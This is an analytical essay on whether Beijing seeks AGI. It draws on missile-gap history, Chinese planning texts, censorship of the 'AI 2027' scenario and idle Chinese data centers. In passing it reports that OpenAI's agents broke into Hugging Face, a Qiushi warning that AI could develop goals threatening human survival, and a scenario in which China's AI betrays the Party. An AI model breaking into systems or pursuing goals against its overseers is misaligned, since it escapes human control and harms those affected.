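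The new figure could be read in two opposite ways, although the tanks and missiles being counted were the same. A government that devotes an eighth of its economy to the military, rather than a sixteenth, seems to want military power very badly, and anyone who already suspected Moscow of seeking superiority could cite the figure as proof. But if Soviet factories were wasteful, each ruble bought less military power than Americans had supposed, and the leadership had more reason to want an end to the arms race. In terms of the spending model, the total had risen because of a new assumption about costs, so the increase was not in itself evidence of greater Soviet ambition.

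Even a correct estimate of what the Soviet military cost might have shown little about what the leaders wanted, because they may not have known the cost themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in his memoirs that in the early 1980s, when he was already a member of the Politburo, he asked to see the real budget and Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, refused. Spending can't show how much a leader values something if he doesn't know what it costs. In 1990 Gorbachev put military spending at 18 percent of national income, a narrower measure than GNP. His figure suggests that the revised estimate was closer to the truth than the old one, though historians still dispute the exact share.

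The dollar estimates had a different flaw, which was that analysts priced Soviet conscripts at American rates of pay, although the Soviet Union paid them very little. When the United States raised military pay to attract volunteers, the estimated dollar cost of the Soviet army rose too. The economist Franklyn Holzman argued that such comparisons exaggerated the Soviet effort, because Soviet planners didn't face American wages and would have chosen a smaller army if they had.

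### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, allowed three panels of outsiders to review the evidence behind the estimates of Soviet strategic forces. Wohlstetter's criticism had helped create pressure for the review. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, usually called Team B, which examined Soviet objectives. The panel said openly in its report that the organizers had picked people known for a more somber view of the Soviet threat.

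Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival reasons as one's own side does. Most American strategists thought that nobody could win a nuclear war. According to Team B, CIA analysts assumed Soviet leaders agreed, and so explained the Soviet buildup as a search for deterrence. The panel argued that under Soviet doctrine, fighting and winning such a war was a serious possibility. The criticism was fair, because Soviet military writing did discuss victory, and the CIA's analysts were more used to counting weapons than reading doctrine.

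But the panel replaced it with an assumption that almost no evidence could disprove. It found no sign of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that Americans had failed to notice. This gets the likelihood ratio backwards, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing if there is no system as if there is one. A failed search therefore can't be a reason to believe in the system. The panel also saw no sign that economic limits were holding back Soviet strategic forces.

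In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet defense spending had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, roughly half its earlier estimate, and that weapons purchases had barely grown. The slowdown had begun at about the time Team B was writing. A 1989 CIA review found that in every major estimate from 1974 to 1986, the agencies had overestimated how fast Moscow would modernize its strategic forces. The slowdown in purchases suggests that the Soviet economy or its factories constrained Moscow more than Team B thought, but it doesn't show that Moscow's aims were peaceful, because Moscow was still adding thousands of weapons to a large arsenal.

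### The comparison with AI

A *Foreign Policy* essay from autumn 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarizes in Russian, uses the missile gap as a warning about AI. It compares the fear of Soviet missiles to the belief that China will reach AGI first unless American laboratories redouble their efforts. It says the Air Force forecast 500 Soviet missiles by 1960, though 1960 was only the earliest date in the agencies' own range. It mainly argues that Washington is measuring the wrong thing, because Americans compare the abilities of the best models while Beijing treats AI as it treated the internet, as something to spread through the economy.

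This is a charge of mirror-imaging, and it may be right. But a leadership that doubts AGI would likely plan for AI in factories, and so would one that expects AGI and wants productive factories in the meantime. Vagle (2026) uses the comparison differently in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, arguing that people who think China would win if America paced its AI development misread Beijing's capabilities.

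The AI debate also involves institutional interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek military contracts and lighter regulation. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the head of Scale AI, which sold AI services to the military, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win "the AI War". His interest, like the Air Force's, is a reason to check the claim but doesn't refute it.

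The comparison fails in several ways. Soviet missiles were hidden, whereas anyone can test the Chinese models that companies release. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best of these are about six and a half months behind American models, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. Outsiders therefore know more about China's current AI abilities than the CIA knew about Soviet missiles in 1960. The harder question is what Beijing wants from the technology. A missile launcher has one obvious purpose, but a data center used to pursue AGI looks the same in satellite photographs as one that runs a shopping site.

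Khrushchev also boasted of missiles he didn't have, so Americans who took him at his word overestimated how many there were. China's leaders hardly mention AGI. If their silence misleads outsiders, it will probably lead them to underestimate how seriously those leaders take it.

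## What Chinese planning documents say about AGI

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), which can mean AGI, appears in a 2017 State Council plan, a 2023 Politburo readout and the 2026 Five-Year Plan. Each mention is brief, and specialists disagree about what it means and how much it matters.

### How specialists read an official text

Analysts reading a planning document look first at who issued it. Five-year plans are among the most authoritative. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, writes in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that these plans shape officials' incentives, budgets and regulation for years. A State Council opinion directs ministries and provinces, and a municipal measure directs one city, while an article in a Party journal may not direct anyone.

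The 2026 plan gives technological self-reliance its own section, while AGI gets the second half of a sentence. The verb for AGI is 探索, "explore", which is weaker than 加快, "accelerate". An official can satisfy an instruction to explore something by funding a few studies. For chips and several other technologies, the drafters demanded "decisive breakthroughs" and "extraordinary measures", according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

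Numerical targets are stronger still, because superiors can check them. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption of AI devices, agents and applications across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). The head of the state planning agency has projected that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. None of the national documents sets a numerical target or a date for AGI.

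In a forum thread titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter argues, without citing a source, that five-year plans usually feed into the promotion criteria for provincial leaders, so a mention of AGI there commits resources in a way that the 2017 plan did not. This is plausible, since local officials did overbuild data centers to meet digitalization targets. However, it is much easier to grade a governor on how many factories use AI than on how well the province has explored a path to AGI.

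Specialists also wait for Party media to explain a new phrase. When the 2026 plan came out, Study Times, the journal of the Central Party School, ran an article on "extraordinary measures". The article gave officials some idea of how far they could go, explaining that the phrase meant new ways of thinking and organizing as well as new policy tools, and citing American and European chip subsidies as examples.

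### One term, two meanings

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 combines 通用, "for general use", with 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". It can mean either an intelligence as general as a person's or AI that serves many purposes, as today's chatbots already do. Heide points out in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators choose between the two meanings by context.

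Chinese official and semi-official writers use 通用人工智能 to mean both AGI and general-purpose AI. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a commentary on whether AI could escape human control. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026) reports Elon Musk's view that humans might no longer control AI once someone achieves 通用人工智能, which here clearly means AGI. But in December 2023, Inner Mongolia hosted a competition for applications of 通用人工智能, which drew more than 120 companies. There the term must have meant general-purpose AI, because AGI did not yet exist.

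Several related terms help to narrow down what an official writer means.

| Chinese term | Literal translation | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | general artificial intelligence | AGI or general-purpose AI |
| 专用人工智能 | specialized artificial intelligence | Systems built for particular tasks |
| 强人工智能 | strong artificial intelligence | AI that thinks as flexibly as a person |
| 通用大模型 | general large model | Existing models that handle many kinds of task |
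| 通用目的技术 | general-purpose technology | A technology used across the economy, such as electricity |
| 超级人工智能 | super artificial intelligence | Superintelligence |

*People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, already uses the term 超级人工智能 (superintelligence). In January 2026 it printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and an AI researcher. Peng observed that people discuss 通用人工智能 with enthusiasm, and treated superintelligence as a separate subject. An official who wanted to write about superintelligence could do so without using an ambiguous phrase.

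### From the 2017 plan to Beijing's measures

The State Council's July 2017 plan includes 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI", among its research topics. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, calls this a single mention in passing. In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, Matthew Johnson instead treats it as the start of a steady rise that turned AGI into a policy goal.

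Johnson also cites the planners' call for AI with 强泛化能力, "strong generalization ability", but the phrase does little to support Johnson's reading. In machine learning, generalization means handling examples that a system did not see in training, as when a spam filter catches a new kind of spam. Researchers wanted this from AI long before anyone in government talked about AGI.

He then says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能, although he has just quoted the 2017 plan using it. The 2017 wording also conflicts with Trivium China's claim that the 2026 plan was the first major national document to mention AGI. Unless the term changed its meaning, it had appeared in a State Council plan almost nine years earlier. In 2026 it appeared in a five-year plan for the first time.

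In October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI, where Xi urged scientists to venture into the field's 无人区, or "uncharted zones". Johnson thinks this presupposed ambitions for AGI even though Xi did not use the term. But leaders say much the same to physicists and biologists, so Xi would probably have said it even if he had never heard of AGI.

The term 通用人工智能 (general AI) appeared in the readout of a Politburo meeting in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the readout, officials should "attach importance to the development of general AI" (重视通用人工智能发展) while building an environment for innovation and guarding against risks. The state-run *Economic Daily* explained that the term meant a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". *People's Daily* contrasted general AI with specialized (专用) AI, which can do only particular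 tasks. It said general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can draw inferences "like a person" (像人一样). Its example was a system that takes in text, images and speech, then uses what it has learned to solve an unfamiliar problem.

Within weeks, the city of Beijing issued 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, measures to promote innovation in 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"). City officials planned to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing center for companies building large models. They also arranged for nine initial partners to supply training data, and promised research on reasoning and on systems that act on their own. One document described the need for computing power as "urgent".

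Most of these measures would help any company that wanted to sell a chatbot. Chan observes that the city seems to use "AI" and 通用人工智能 almost interchangeably, and that it describes familiar support for data, computing and applications without suggesting a radical change in society. Heide, however, sees a clear shift toward the approach of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The city wanted to explore 通用人工智能新路径, "new paths to general AI", through robots and systems modeled on the brain, which suggests that it had in mind a technology that did not yet exist. It also showed interest in 人类意图对齐, "alignment with human intentions", which companies trying to build AGI research, but which also matters for ordinary chatbots because they need to do what customers ask.

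Other local governments used the term in varied ways. In April 2025 Shanghai divided its program for 通用人工智能 into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Embodied intelligence covers robots, many of which do narrow jobs. The city seems to have used the term as a convenient heading for whatever it wanted to support in AI.

### From the 2025 study session to the Five-Year Plan

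Xi returned to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model impressed engineers worldwide. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new scientific and industrial revolution, but did not mention 通用人工智能 (AGI). Johnson still reads the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI, relying heavily on Xi's phrase 占领先机、赢得优势, which he translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese has no word for "decisive". 占领先机 means roughly to get in first, and Johnson translates it later in the same article as "gaining the upper hand". His first translation could lead readers to conclude wrongly that Xi had called AGI decisive.

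At a meeting in June 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its officials to plan 通用大模型和行业专用大模型 (general large models and industry-specific large models). The ministry's wording refers to general models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, which companies were already selling, and to specialized models for industries such as steelmaking or logistics. It shows the ministry wanted factories to use capable AI. Johnson says the meeting wrote AGI into national industrial strategy. This conclusion depends on assuming that every capable general model is a step toward AGI, which many engineers believe but the ministry did not say.

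The State Council's AI Plus opinions followed in August. The Council expected AI to cause a 生产力革命性跃迁, or "revolutionary leap in productive forces", and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, productive forces include workers' skills and tools, while relations of production concern who owns what and who works for whom. The opinions do not refer directly to AGI. Their language is bolder than a ministry would need to promote better software, but steam engines and electricity also transformed production, so a leap in productive forces need not mean AGI. Chan compares AI Plus to the 2015 "Internet Plus" initiative, which aimed to spread the internet through the economy.

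A signed essay in the Party theory journal Hongqi Wengao supports that comparison. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei writes that AI is a general-purpose technology (通用目的技术) whose ultimate role is as a new "production tool" (生产工具). He warns that people who treat AI as a mysterious digital life form could lead the country into strategic misjudgment. He also hopes that China can avoid depending on what he calls the West's "brute-force aesthetics" of piling up computing power and electricity. The essay's publication in a Party journal three months after the Five-Year Plan shows that this view was at least acceptable, though one scholar's essay isn't policy.

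One sentence in the plan encourages innovation in systems that combine text with images, in AI agents, in robots and in swarms of cooperating machines, and ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". Trivium China thinks "explore" may reflect doubts in Beijing about whether scaling up today's models is the only route to more general AI, or reluctance to build national strategy around a contested idea. Concordia AI adds that "exploring" implies neither a near date for general AI nor confidence in any one approach.

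The plan also calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The only dangers it names are data misuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Leaders who expected AGI by 2030 might have named more serious dangers, although officials writing a public economic plan have little reason to alarm investors.

The plan also mentions very large computing clusters. This is consistent with a bid for AGI, but a country that wanted AI in every factory would need large clusters too. In October 2026, *People's Daily* celebrated China's first computing pool on the scale of 100,000 AI processors, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *官媒：中国AI发展未跑偏 无需崇洋媚外*. Such a pool can serve thousands of separate customers without being used for one giant model.

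### What word counts can establish

Concordia AI counts 30 mentions of AI in the 2026 plan, while another count gives 52, up from six in the 2021 plan. People often use different rules for counting. For example, some include headings, and some treat several uses in one passage as a single mention. The search term also matters. A search for 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") also returns every instance of 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence"), and a search for 智能 ("intelligent" or "smart") also returns the terms for smartphones and smart factories.

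The rise from six mentions of AI in the 2021 plan to 52 in the 2026 plan is good evidence that AI has become a higher priority, provided the mentions are counted by the same rule. The two plans are the same kind of document, drafted in much the same way for the same readers. But the count can't show what officials want AI for. Concordia AI notes that the 2021 plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, whereas the 2026 plan focuses on using it to raise productivity. An analyst who took the higher count as a sign of growing belief in AGI would miss this shift away from frontier research.

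Counting mentions of 通用人工智能 is even less helpful. The term appears once in the 2017 plan and once in the 2026 plan, but not in the 2025 study session or the AI Plus opinions, so its use in national texts has not risen steadily, contrary to Johnson's account. His better evidence is the growing number of local programs and research institutes with the term in their names. One of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, set out in 2020 to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, and two national ministries backed it.

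### Two readings of the same passages

The best passages for testing the two readings are the 2023 *People's Daily* explanation, which defines the term, and the clause in the 2026 plan, which is the highest-ranking document.

Chan cites the *People's Daily* article as evidence for "general-purpose AI", and its contrast between general and specialized systems does support that reading. The abilities it describes were also close to what OpenAI had claimed for GPT-4 a month before the Politburo meeting. But "strong AI" and the comparison with a person would be odd ways to describe a merely versatile tool, and "AGI" fits them better. Even so, the article sets no threshold for capability, and a system could draw inferences like a person yet be worse than most people at most jobs. The article also doesn't indicate when such a system might arrive or what its owner would gain.

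In the 2026 plan, "general-purpose AI" is harder to defend as a translation of 通用人工智能. The plan calls for exploring a path to 通用人工智能, and there would be little reason to do so if the term meant general-purpose AI, which already existed in March 2026. The drafters also had a different name for existing systems, since the plan elsewhere calls for general-purpose large models to develop alongside industry-specific ones. They probably had in mind something more capable that nobody had yet built, so AGI is a reasonable translation.

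Even if Chan is wrong about the translation, that doesn't make Johnson right about AGI's importance. If AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy by 2025, the plan that followed would have been an obvious place to give it a target, a program or at least a stronger verb. Instead, the plan used strong verbs for chips and set targets for AI adoption. So Chan may still be right that AGI was not the leadership's main concern. The evidence is consistent with leaders who thought AGI was possible and worth some research but were not prepared to organize the economy around it.

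Frontier research and adoption may well support each other, since wider use brings in revenue and data that laboratories can use to build better models. Johnson could therefore reply that everything in the AI Plus plan also serves AGI. But by this argument, any ambitious AI policy would count as evidence of a drive for AGI, even if the government behind it had never heard of AGI.

### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

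In mid-November 2026, days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an article warning that after an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collected reactions to the article in *Trump on superintelligence*.

智能爆发 could mean "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems could improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass people. But 爆发 is the word for a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of a war, while a bomb's explosion is usually 爆炸. Some Chinese readers took the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which might mean only a period of rapid progress. The warning about human survival makes "intelligence explosion" the more likely meaning, since a period of rapid progress alone would hardly threaten humanity.

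Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator had already warned, in its 2025 safety framework, of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" after which AI might compete with humans for control. Zhong's commentary of July 2026 had also called loss of control a real risk, but it appeared only on *Qiushi*'s website.

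The weight of an article in *Qiushi* depends on who wrote it. An issue typically opens with a speech by Xi, followed by a piece from the editorial department and articles by officials and scholars. Manoj's *Deep dive into Qiushi's latest edition* describes an issue that began with Xi's remarks on future industries and later included a professor's article on how language models affect the production of knowledge. In May 2026 the journal published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article on the AI frontier by the president of a state think tank (Yu, 2026). Contributors like him know what the leadership will tolerate, but they aren't announcing its decisions. Some readers may take the November warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

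The *Qiushi* article didn't call for AI development to slow down. Two months earlier, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an essay on AI's dangers. His main worry was that deepfakes and influence operations would damage social stability, and Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. The *Qiushi* article is good evidence that the Party now lets its main theory journal discuss an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility. It is much weaker evidence that Xi expects one, and it contains no sign that he has changed his plans because of that possibility.

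### Silence and censorship

If officials seldom write about AGI, what they stop others from writing may be informative. "AI 2027", a scenario that five American forecasters published in April 2025, is a test case. In it, Chinese spies steal an American model, Beijing gathers its AI research around a single company, and China's own AI eventually betrays the Party. One branch includes a coup.

The scenario's website remained accessible from China without special software. Within a day, Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream outlets, carried an article that repeated its predictions about AGI and superintelligence in 2027 but left everything about China out of the timeline. An uploader on the video site Bilibili posted the opening of a long interview with two of the forecasters but not the later sections, which included one on the race with China. A post on the technology site Juejin kept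 almost everything, even the material on Taiwan, by calling the scenario science fiction, and had 24 views two weeks later.

The cuts don't show that Beijing wanted to hide its interest in an AGI race, because a Chinese editor who knew nothing of Beijing's plans would still cut a story about a coup against the Party. Nobody outside can tell whether the cuts came from a cautious writer, an editor, a publisher's rules or an order from above. The speed of publication makes a special order about AGI less likely, since officials would have needed to read a long English report and issue instructions within hours. The articles also aren't independent evidence. Several made the same mistake about the report's length, which suggests that some were copied from others.

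The lack of a ban is just as ambiguous. Censors worry most about material that could mobilize large numbers of people, and most of these posts had tiny audiences. A question about the report, posted on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, drew more than 155,000 views, but censors had little to fear from it because many of those who answered complained that the report was biased against China or dismissed it as half science fiction.

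Writers also censor themselves for reasons unrelated to AGI. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that advanced AI might lead society toward communism or toward rule by a few technology companies. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he stopped soon after he began describing the communist future, saying he was afraid of the censors. He wrote freely about machines surpassing him at his own job, so he evidently considered communism the more dangerous subject. The post stayed online, and a state-owned newspaper covered it sympathetically.

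A change in censorship would be more informative than any single omission. If censors began to block foreign forecasts of AGI consistently while state media repeated one approved account of China's aims, the leadership's approach to AGI would probably have changed. Even then, leaders might only want to prevent panic about jobs.

Omissions are also more informative when the writer had a good reason to mention the subject. In October 2026 *People's Daily* answered online critics who said China was wasting AI on short dramas and videos while Americans used it for programming and research. To show that the country was aiming higher, the newspaper cited fusion research, the space station and faster drug development, and praised China's emphasis on applications. In *Lianhe Zaobao*'s account of the article, AGI appears only in the name of a Shanghai laboratory's science program. The article would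 have been a good place to call AGI a national mission if the newspaper regarded it as one. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission, since the government had published its intention to explore paths to 通用人工智能 seven months earlier.

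## China's underused data centers

In early 2025, people often cited idle data centers as evidence that nobody in China expected AGI. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate attributed the country's scattered, half-used clusters to a lack of belief in AGI, and the newsletter concluded that centralizing them, together with a change in official language, could signal growing belief. By late 2026, companies were building very large computing campuses in Inner Mongolia, so the argument can now be checked against what happened.

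### The boom of 2023 and 2024

China's data center building program began before ChatGPT. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that the state planning agency announced "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in 2021 to turn poorer western provinces into hubs for storing and processing data. Land and electricity are cheap in those provinces, but most of the customers are in the east. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, local governments and investors rushed to build data centers for AI, officially called intelligent computing centers (智算中心).

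Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 centers were running by the end of 2024. The first figure came from KZ Consulting, a market research firm, and the second from an industry association with ties to the state. Sixth Tone also gives a figure of over 500, but for late 2023 to early 2024, which makes the boom look much faster. Liu (2024), in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, attributes another common figure, more than 250 AI centers built or under construction by June 2024, to China Telecom's research institute.

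In a July 2025 Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025), an engineer at a government think tank said the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centers. This figure covers computing centers in general, so it shouldn't be compared with the 250.

Reuters also reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in such centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Eleven projects were canceled in 2023, and over 100 in the 18 months before the report. This roughly sixfold rise in the monthly rate suggests that local governments were losing confidence, though investment also rose tenfold, and governments that start many more projects will abandon more.

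### How much of the capacity was idle

Chinese journalists noticed the problem well before Western ones. By September 2024, they had reported that operators had overestimated demand and lacked the skills for complex AI work, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024). Two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, were the source of the figure in Chen's article that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused. Four unnamed sources gave Reuters a similar estimate of 20 to 30 percent utilization.

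Official figures are a little higher. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, found that China used 36.8 percent of its AI computing capacity in 2025. Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos* reports this figure, citing the South China Morning Post.

Several other percentages measure different things, though they look comparable. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a state research center's finding that companies' privately held servers used less than 5 percent of their capacity, but that figure is for ordinary central processors, not AI chips. CAICT also puts China's "cloud utilization rate" at about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, who cites these numbers in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), attributes the gap to state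 firms and agencies that run their own machines instead of renting from cloud companies.

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering has said that China uses only 30 percent of its computing power. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) compares this with an estimate that OpenAI achieved 32 to 36 percent while training GPT-4. The OpenAI estimate describes how much of their theoretical speed the chips delivered while running, not how many of them were in use. Even a cluster that never stops can score a third on that measure.

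Rental prices are harder to misread. Chen reported that a server with eight Nvidia H100s rented for about 75,000 yuan a month, down from a peak of around 180,000. If only poor chips were in surplus, the H100's price should have held up, because it was among the best chips anyone in China could rent and Nvidia couldn't legally sell it there.

### Why the builders got it wrong

Local officials had computing targets to meet, and because these counted installed capacity, idle chips helped meet them as much as busy ones. In 2023, the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set numerical goals for each year up to 2025. By then, China was to have over 300 exaflops of computing power (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), 35 percent of it for AI.

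A project manager told Reuters that investors expected the government and state-owned firms to rent whatever they built. Subsidies made the risk look even smaller. Another project manager told Chen that some developers used data centers to obtain cheap electricity or state-backed loans, and left the facilities unused. Those idle facilities aren't evidence of what anyone expected from AI, because the developers could make money without running any models.

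Many centers were also too far from their customers. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip between Beijing and Urumqi, in the far west, takes at least 24 milliseconds. The government had set a maximum delay of 20 milliseconds for its western centers by 2025, and many remote ones missed it. Delay matters little for training a model, but it matters a lot for applications that need an immediate response, such as financial trading.

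Distant centers could have specialized in training if they had been larger. But many early ones had only a few dozen to a couple of hundred machines, according to Hong Rui, the president of a computing company. Developers of the largest models wanted pools of over 10,000 chips. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so splitting the work between distant sites slows it down badly. A developer who needs 10,000 linked chips therefore can't use twenty centers with 1,000 chips each, even though they have 20,000 in total.

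Some centers used Nvidia chips and others used Huawei's Ascend chips, and software written for one doesn't run on the other without extra work. Operators also had to keep large clusters running despite frequent hardware failures, which few of the newcomers had done before.

Demand changed while the data centers were being built, which took one to two years for each. By mid-2024, many Chinese companies had decided that training ever larger models was not worth the cost. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, said his company would no longer pursue the largest ones. Sixth Tone cites a report that of 144 companies that registered language models in 2024, only about a tenth were still investing in large-scale training a year later. Most of the others were adapting existing models, typically DeepSeek's. Lee argued that no company should insist on training its own model if the result was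 no better than one it could get for free, a view that even someone who expected AGI within five years could have shared.

### Beijing's response

In July 2025 Xi asked a conference on urban policy whether every province really needed to develop the same industries, and named AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. A leader who expected AGI would also have objected to spreading scarce chips across dozens of provincial projects, and would have had more reason to stop it than a leader who saw AI as one industry among many. Xi's question therefore need not mean that he doubted AI.

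The planning agency had already begun a national review. The agency tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted new centers to have a signed customer and a minimum utilization rate. Beijing was concerned about unused capacity before the AI boom, since its data-center plan for 2021–2023 included utilization goals, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

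For existing centers, MIIT and the three state telecom companies began working on a national network that would pool and sell spare capacity. They aimed to connect public computing centers under common standards by 2028. A customer would state how much computing power it needed, and the network would supply it from any center, using whatever chips were free.

This could work for inference, but it would do little for a developer training a frontier model, because software can't remove the delays between data centers as far apart as Urumqi and Beijing. The network is therefore consistent with a government that wants cheap AI for ordinary businesses. But a government that expected AGI would also want to use badly placed chips, so the network is weak evidence either way. Schaefer thinks export controls explain much of Beijing's interest in efficiency, since the state can improve how companies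 use their hardware more easily than it can speed up chip research.

### Three explanations

The idle centers have at least three possible explanations. Perhaps nobody expected demand on the scale that AGI would require. Perhaps the leaders expected it, but local incentives led to wasteful spending. Or the chips may have been unsuitable, in which case the idleness is not evidence of what the leaders believed. Each explanation implies something different about the centers.

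| Explanation | Cluster size | Chip type | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expected AGI-scale demand | Small everywhere, even where builders could get more chips | Mostly chips suited to everyday inference | No owner willing to pay for a very large cluster |
| Leaders expected it, but local incentives wasted the money | Small local centers alongside a few large national ones | Whatever local builders could buy, with the best chips kept for national projects | Local governments and newcomers own most idle centers |
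| The chips were unsuitable | Idle centers of every size | Weak or mismatched chips idle, good ones busy | Idle centers among all kinds of owner |

Some Chinese buyers thought big, although the small clusters seem to suggest that nobody expected much. According to Wallstreetcn, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, and by January 2025 China Telecom had pools of 10,000 chips in several regions. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Bloomberg found plans to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China's western deserts. One compound backed by the Xinjiang government was to get about 70 percent of the computing power, or roughly 80,000 chips if they were all alike. American officials believed that only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, so the developers probably couldn't have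 carried out the plan, but it still shows that someone wanted a very large cluster.

None of the explanations fits the types of chip neatly. Hong says the owners of the small early centers had chosen equipment for training large models. They evidently expected high demand for training and wrongly thought they could meet it with so few machines. Unsuitable chips explain part of the idleness, especially where centers mixed incompatible hardware, but not why H100 rental prices fell by more than half or why some buyers left Nvidia A100s unopened.

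The best evidence that local incentives led to the underuse is who owned the struggling data centers. They belonged largely to local governments and speculators, while the big technology companies kept buying chips. This doesn't show that China's leaders expected AGI, because local officials would have wasted the money in much the same way if Beijing had only wanted more cloud computing, which was roughly its aim when it launched the western program in 2022.

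One part of the skeptic's argument is stronger. For about two years the leadership let scarce chips spread across hundreds of sites, with no sign of a large national cluster. Leaders who were sure that AGI was imminent and decisive would probably have stepped in sooner. This is moderate evidence that Xi and his colleagues weren't sure of that in 2023 and 2024. It is much weaker evidence about whether they expected AGI to arrive at all.

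### Idle chips in the United States

American companies have had idle chips too. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company had chips in storage that it couldn't plug in because it didn't have enough buildings with power. Microsoft had bought chips faster than utilities could connect them, so the idle chips were poor evidence that it had lost faith in AI. Fortune (2025) reported in August that grid limits increasingly constrained American AI, whereas Chinese specialists considered the supply of power a "solved problem".

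Unlike an American chip without electricity, a Chinese data center without customers shows that demand fell short of what the builder expected, which is evidence that the builder was too optimistic. Sixth Tone compares the Chinese centers to the fiber-optic cables that American companies laid in the late 1990s, of which 85 to 95 percent reportedly lay unused after the dot-com crash. Those companies had expected too much of the internet too soon. Internet companies later used the same cables to grow.

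Falling GPU rents don't indicate disbelief in AGI either. In the United States, H100 rents fell from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to around $2 by late 2024, according to Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s*. American laboratories were planning much larger clusters at the time.

### What changed in Ulanqab

In autumn 2026, Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu of the *Financial Times* reported that companies were building or planning 89 data centers in Ulanqab, a city of under two million people in Inner Mongolia, about 350 kilometers from Beijing. The newspaper *Al Bayan* published their article in Arabic. An executive in the region told the reporters that companies had committed to about 15 gigawatts of capacity there. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, all the data centers operating in China have 24 gigawatts of capacity, and those in the United States have 56.

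Most of those 15 gigawatts are still only planned. According to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*, Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, which works out to an average of about half a gigawatt. But the city's main development zone had 22 projects under construction this autumn, with nearly 30,000 workers.

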